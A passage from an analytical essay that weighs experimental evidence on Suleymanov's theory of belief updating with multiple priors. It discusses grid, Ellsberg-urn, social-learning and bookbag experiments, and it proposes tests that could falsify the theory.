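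Chan and colleagues attribute the effect to confidence. Using viewing time as an instrumental variable, they estimate that each extra percentage point of confidence in the prior reduces updating by 0.175 points. That estimate is valid only if viewing time affected updating solely through confidence, which the fixed order makes doubtful. Without the instrument, they found no significant relationship between confidence and updating.

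### What the grids imply for each theory

A vaguer base rate reduced the weight people gave to the prior, as Suleymanov's explanation of base-rate neglect predicts. However, he attributes conservatism to doubt about the signal's accuracy, which the experimenters stated exactly and in the same way in both conditions. Conservatism was still severe, and it was more severe in the condition with the clearer prior.

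Whether this contradicts the theory depends on what participants were unsure about. Suppose a grid has 70 white squares and a test is 80 per cent accurate. After a brief view, any number of white squares from 60 to 80 seems plausible, while after a long view only 70 does. The table shows the weights that follow if people keep only the most likely prior. In the third row, the test's accuracy can also be anywhere between 50 and 90 per cent, separately for successes and failures.

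| What the person doubts | Long view | Brief view |
|---|---|---|
| The share of white squares | c = 1, d = 1 | c = 1.35, d = 1.06 |
| The share, separately for correct and mistaken test results | c = 1, d = 1 | c = 1, d = 0.82 |
| The share and the test's accuracy | c = 0.42, d = 1 | c = 0.78, d = 1.06 |
| Actual estimates | c = 0.24, d = 0.88 | c = 0.35, d = 0.76 |

The top row is the most natural description of someone who has glimpsed a grid. They conclude there were probably 80 white squares if the test is positive and 60 if it is negative. This increases the weight on the signal, as in the data, but does not reduce the weight on the prior.

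Suleymanov can lower d only by using the second row, which allows the share of white squares to differ between tests that turn out right and tests that turn out wrong. This is a strange thing to believe, because people see the grid before the test takes place.

The third row shows that the theory can accommodate strong conservatism with a clear prior. Someone who doubts the test and trusts the prior is conservative. When the prior also becomes vague, the person revises it in the direction of the signal, which offsets some of the conservatism. But this version requires people to doubt an accuracy they were told exactly, and d again does not fall. Each of the three versions reproduces part of the result, but none reproduces both a higher c and a lower d.

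Chan and colleagues point out that maximum likelihood updating on its own predicts over-updating after the brief view, which they did not find. They add, however, that a switch to the likeliest prior might explain why people under-updated less in that condition. The third row has this pattern, since its answers fall short of the Bayesian update in both conditions, but by less after a brief view.

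Their remarks about noise seem to conflict. They write that the standard model of noisy cognition cannot explain the results alone, but later that the estimated weights are consistent with noise and with salience. The predictions depend on the kind of noise. A noisier impression of the grid would lower d, which did fall. Noise that pulls the final answer towards 50 per cent would lower both weights after a brief view, but c rose. If the prior and the evidence compete for attention, the two weights should move in opposite directions, as they did. This explanation therefore fits this experiment better than either noise or ambiguity does.

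The confidence data count against the claim that people know they have simplified. After a long view, when the inputs were clearest, participants' average confidence in their updated answers was 73 percentage points higher than the share of those answers that were close to correct. After a brief view, the gap was 51 points. Participants may still have doubted the test's accuracy, which nobody asked them about, but they showed little sign of thinking their answers were rough.

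### News about an ambiguous urn

Other experiments use real ambiguity, so its source is clear. In *A Dynamic Ellsberg Urn Experiment*, Dominiak, Dürsch and Lefort (2009) used 30 balls, 10 yellow and 20 blue or green in an unknown mix. Participants in Mannheim chose between betting on yellow and betting on blue, and between betting on "yellow or green" and betting on "blue or green". They then made the same choices assuming the ball was not green. Each winning bet paid €4. Dominiak and colleagues removed six people who had no preference in at least one choice and analysed the remaining 84.

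After this news, anyone with the usual Ellsberg preferences must give up either dynamic consistency (keeping to earlier plans) or consequentialism (considering only what can still happen). In the experiment, 77 per cent of participants acted in line with consequentialism and 32 per cent with dynamic consistency. The journal version, by Dominiak, Duersch and Lefort (2012), reports a larger difference among people who dislike ambiguity. This supports the general approach of Suleymanov's rule, which keeps consequentialism and gives up dynamic consistency.

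But the choices better fit a different way of updating the set of priors. Of the 35 ambiguity-averse participants who respected consequentialism, 29 bet on yellow after the news, as they would if they updated every prior and judged each bet by its worst case. Only six bet on blue, as maximum likelihood updating implies. Michèle Cohen and colleagues had found much the same in an earlier experiment with hypothetical bets.

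This is weaker evidence against maximum likelihood updating than it looks, because the instructions said that if the first ball was green, the experimenters would keep drawing until they got another colour. Participants who took this literally would know that the final ball could not be green whatever the mix, so they would learn nothing from the news about the number of blue balls. Maximum likelihood updating would then also keep every prior.

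Suleymanov is more interested in the ambiguity-neutral participants, because his model describes people who bet as if they had a single prior but update as if they had several. Of the 32 people in this group, 11 did not behave like Bayesians after the news. He cites this as evidence that ambiguity can affect updating without affecting initial bets.

The details support Suleymanov's explanation less. Once green is impossible, betting on "yellow or green" is the same as betting on yellow, and betting on "blue or green" is the same as betting on blue. Yet eight of the 11 people ranked the first pair of bets, yellow and blue, differently from the pair that included green. Suleymanov's rule doesn't allow this, because it gives zero probability to any outcome the evidence has excluded. The other three could be following the rule. But if all 11 had chosen at random among the non-Bayesian patterns,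 about a third would have ranked both pairs the same way, as consequentialism requires. Three of 11 is close to that, so carelessness explains the group's choices about as well as ambiguity does.

People only imagined the news in the first experiment, but Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2021), in *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism Under Ambiguity*, gave 157 participants in Rotterdam real information about a card from a bag of 200. Of the 100 odd-numbered cards, 33 were red and the other 67 were blue or yellow in an unknown mix. The even-numbered cards had the same composition. Participants chose a colour to bet on if the card was odd and a colour to bet on if it was even. They then learned whether it was odd or even and chose again.

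Before learning whether the card was odd or even, people could avoid the ambiguity by betting on blue for odd cards and yellow for even ones, which gave them 67 winning cards out of 200 whatever the mix. Once they knew that the card was odd, the bet on blue became ambiguous, and an ambiguity-averse person would want to switch to red. About a third of participants were ambiguity-averse, and most of them behaved consistently with consequentialism but violated dynamic consistency.

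Another 42 per cent were ambiguity-neutral, and around two thirds of those satisfied both principles, as Bayesians do. Suleymanov cites the finding that about one in five ambiguity-neutral people violated dynamic consistency, but his rule does not predict these violations. Half of the cards are odd under every possible mix, so learning that a card is odd cannot make one prior more likely than another. His rule therefore keeps the benchmark prior and updates it by Bayes' rule. Some ambiguity-neutral people depart from Bayes' rule in these experiments, but that does not show that they are selecting the most likely prior.

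### Sources of unknown quality

In Suleymanov's theory, conservatism comes from doubt about signals. Epstein and Halevy (2023), in *Hard-to-Interpret Signals*, gave some participants signals of known accuracy and others ambiguous signals, which people can interpret in more than one way. The group with ambiguous signals departed further from Bayesian updating, as an ambiguity theory predicts. But people often fail to follow Bayes' rule even when they know a signal's accuracy, so the ambiguity that the experimenters added explains only the difference between the groups.

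The experiment in Yucheng Liang's *Learning from Unknown Information Sources* comes closer to measuring conservatism. A source could have either high or low accuracy, and a Bayesian should treat it as having intermediate accuracy. Participants reacted less to such a source than to one with a known intermediate accuracy, especially when the news was good.

The weaker reaction resembles the conservatism that Suleymanov derives. But his rule gives the Bayesian answer when the two states are equally likely and the source is equally accurate in both, as it does with mirror-image bags. The difference in how people react to good and bad news also suggests that they dislike uncertain sources, as Liang proposes. Suleymanov's basic model does not include this dislike.

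Denis Shishkin and Pietro Ortoleva tested the opposite rule, in which people update every prior. Participants bet on an urn with known contents and received a message that was true or false depending on a draw from an Ellsberg urn. If people update every prior, the message turns a known probability into a range (an effect called dilation), so those who dislike ambiguity should value their bets less. Participants who disliked ambiguity did not change their valuations, but those who liked it valued their bets more.

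Suleymanov's rule can explain the lack of change. If the urn is half red and half blue, each message is equally probable however reliable the messages are, so the person keeps their benchmark belief about reliability. If that benchmark is that a message is as likely to be false as true, the message has no effect. But a person who ignored messages they could not interpret would behave the same way.

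The strongest support for selecting priors by likelihood comes from a social-learning experiment that Roberta De Filippis, Antonio Guarino, Philippe Jehiel and Toru Kitagawa published in 2022. Participants took turns predicting the value of a good. The second person made one prediction after seeing the first person's, and another after receiving a private signal. They gave the signal about the weight that a Bayesian would when it agreed with their earlier prediction, but too much weight when it disagreed.

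To see how multiple priors could produce this, suppose the value is equally likely to be high or low, and the first person predicts "high". If that person reasoned well, the probability that the value is high is 70 per cent, but if they were guessing, it is still 50 per cent. The second person's best estimate is 70 per cent, but they consider anything from 50 to 70 per cent plausible. This second person then receives a signal that is 70 per cent accurate.

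After a "high" signal, the second person keeps the prior of 70 per cent, because that prior makes the signal most probable, and gives the Bayesian answer of 84 per cent. A "low" signal is most probable under the prior of 50 per cent, so the second person decides that the first was guessing and drops to 30 per cent, whereas a Bayesian who started at 70 per cent would drop only to 50. The second person therefore over-updates only when the signal contradicts their view, as the participants did.

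De Filippis and colleagues explain their data with a version of maximum likelihood updating that keeps only the priors whose likelihood is above a threshold. They reject the rule that updates every prior. Base-rate neglect with c = 1 fits less well because it also predicts that people will respond too little to agreeing signals.

The result depends on where the best guess lies within the set. In the example it is at the top, so an agreeing signal changes nothing. Suleymanov's theorem excludes this case because it requires the benchmark to lie strictly inside the limits. The experiment therefore supports the general idea of selecting priors more than it supports his particular model. Participants also really did not know how well the other person had reasoned, so the experiment does not show that people doubt a base rate printed on the page.

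### The same person with and without ambiguity

In *Learning Under Uncertainty with Multiple Priors*, Bland and Rosokha (2021) compared how the same people bet when the prior was known and when it was ambiguous. They had 84 students at the University of Texas at Austin bet on draws from urns of four marbles, of which one, two or three could be black. For a "compound" urn, the students saw the experimenters choose it at random from a group of urns with known contents. For an ambiguous urn, the students did not know how two of the four marbles had been chosen. They chose between bets and sure amounts of money before any draws, after three draws and after six.

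Bland and Rosokha then estimated what share of people fitted each of two models. In the first, people apply Bayes' rule to a single prior. In the second, they keep every prior that passes a likelihood threshold, update them, and judge each bet by its worst case.

| Compound urn | Ambiguous urn | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Single prior | Single prior | 60% |
| Single prior | Multiple priors | 25% |
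| Multiple priors | Multiple priors | 9% |
| Multiple priors | Single prior | 6% |

About a third of participants used multiple priors for the ambiguous urn, compared with 15 per cent for the compound one, so ambiguity changes how a sizeable minority learns. But conservatism and base-rate neglect are widespread in the classic bookbag task, which resembles the compound urn. If these shares are typical, multiple priors cannot explain most of the bias in the bookbag task.

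These shares depend on which priors the researchers allow. The figures in the table come from a model in which people may hold beliefs that the urns' known contents rule out, such as a 90 per cent chance of black. When Bland and Rosokha allowed only beliefs about the three possible urns, 58 per cent of people appeared to use multiple priors for both types of urn, but that version fitted the data far worse. When they kept the flexible priors but ruled out impossible chances of black, the main results barely changed.

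The poor fit of the stricter version gives Suleymanov's reply some support, because it suggests that people do not simply adopt the description they are given. Even so, most people's choices were consistent with a single wrong prior and did not require a set of priors. The study counts as Bayesian anyone who updates a single prior of their own, including people whose answers an experimenter would mark as wrong. Its model of multiple priors also differs from Suleymanov's because it assumes that people judge bets by the worst case. Some ambiguity-neutral people who follow his rule could therefore have ended up in the single-prior group.

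### Could the theory fail?

Suleymanov's theory needs one set of priors for conservatism, another for base-rate neglect and a third for both together. If researchers choose the set after seeing people's answers, they should expect the theory to fit those answers.

The theory rules out some answers, since a person's answers must meet the six conditions of Suleymanov's theorem. The theorem also allows a much stronger test, because a researcher can infer the set from some of a person's answers and use it to predict others. The person described earlier, for example, thinks that two bags are equally likely and that the main colour makes up between 50 and 90 per cent of each, with a best guess of 80. A researcher can infer the limits of 50 and 90 from this person's answers to two less familiar announcements.

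| Announcement | Bayesian answer for the mostly red bag | Answer under Suleymanov's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Not a blue chip from the mostly red bag | 44% (odds 0.8) | 47% (odds 0.9) |
| Not a blue chip from the mostly blue bag | 83% (odds 5) | 67% (odds 2) |
| A red chip | 80% (odds 4) | 64% (odds 1.8) |

A red chip rules out both kinds of blue chip, so under the rule the odds after a red chip must equal the product of the odds in the first two rows (0.9 × 2 = 1.8). A researcher could ask the two unfamiliar questions first and use the answers to predict the answer to the ordinary one. If someone gave the Bayesian answers to the first two and then said 64 per cent after a red chip, the theory would be wrong about that person.

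Bayesians would also pass this test, since 0.8 × 5 = 4, so a match would support the theory only among people who update conservatively. Answers are also noisy, so the experimenter would need to repeat the questions, but the difference between 67 and 83 per cent is large enough to detect.

An easier experiment could vary the type of ambiguity. One group would learn that the two bags are mirror images with an unknown mix, and another that the bags' mixes are unknown and unrelated. With equal priors, Suleymanov's rule predicts Bayesian answers in the first group and can produce conservatism in the second. If conservatism instead comes from the difficulty of the problem, there is no obvious reason for it to disappear when the bags are mirror images. People are conservative in the usual bookbag experiment, which also has mirror-image bags.

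Suleymanov reports no experiment that infers a set from some answers and tests it on others, and none of the experiments described here does so either. Chan and colleagues came closest to measuring doubt independently. They asked people how confident they were in a single estimate of the prior, but not which other values they considered plausible, and they did not ask about the accuracy of the test.
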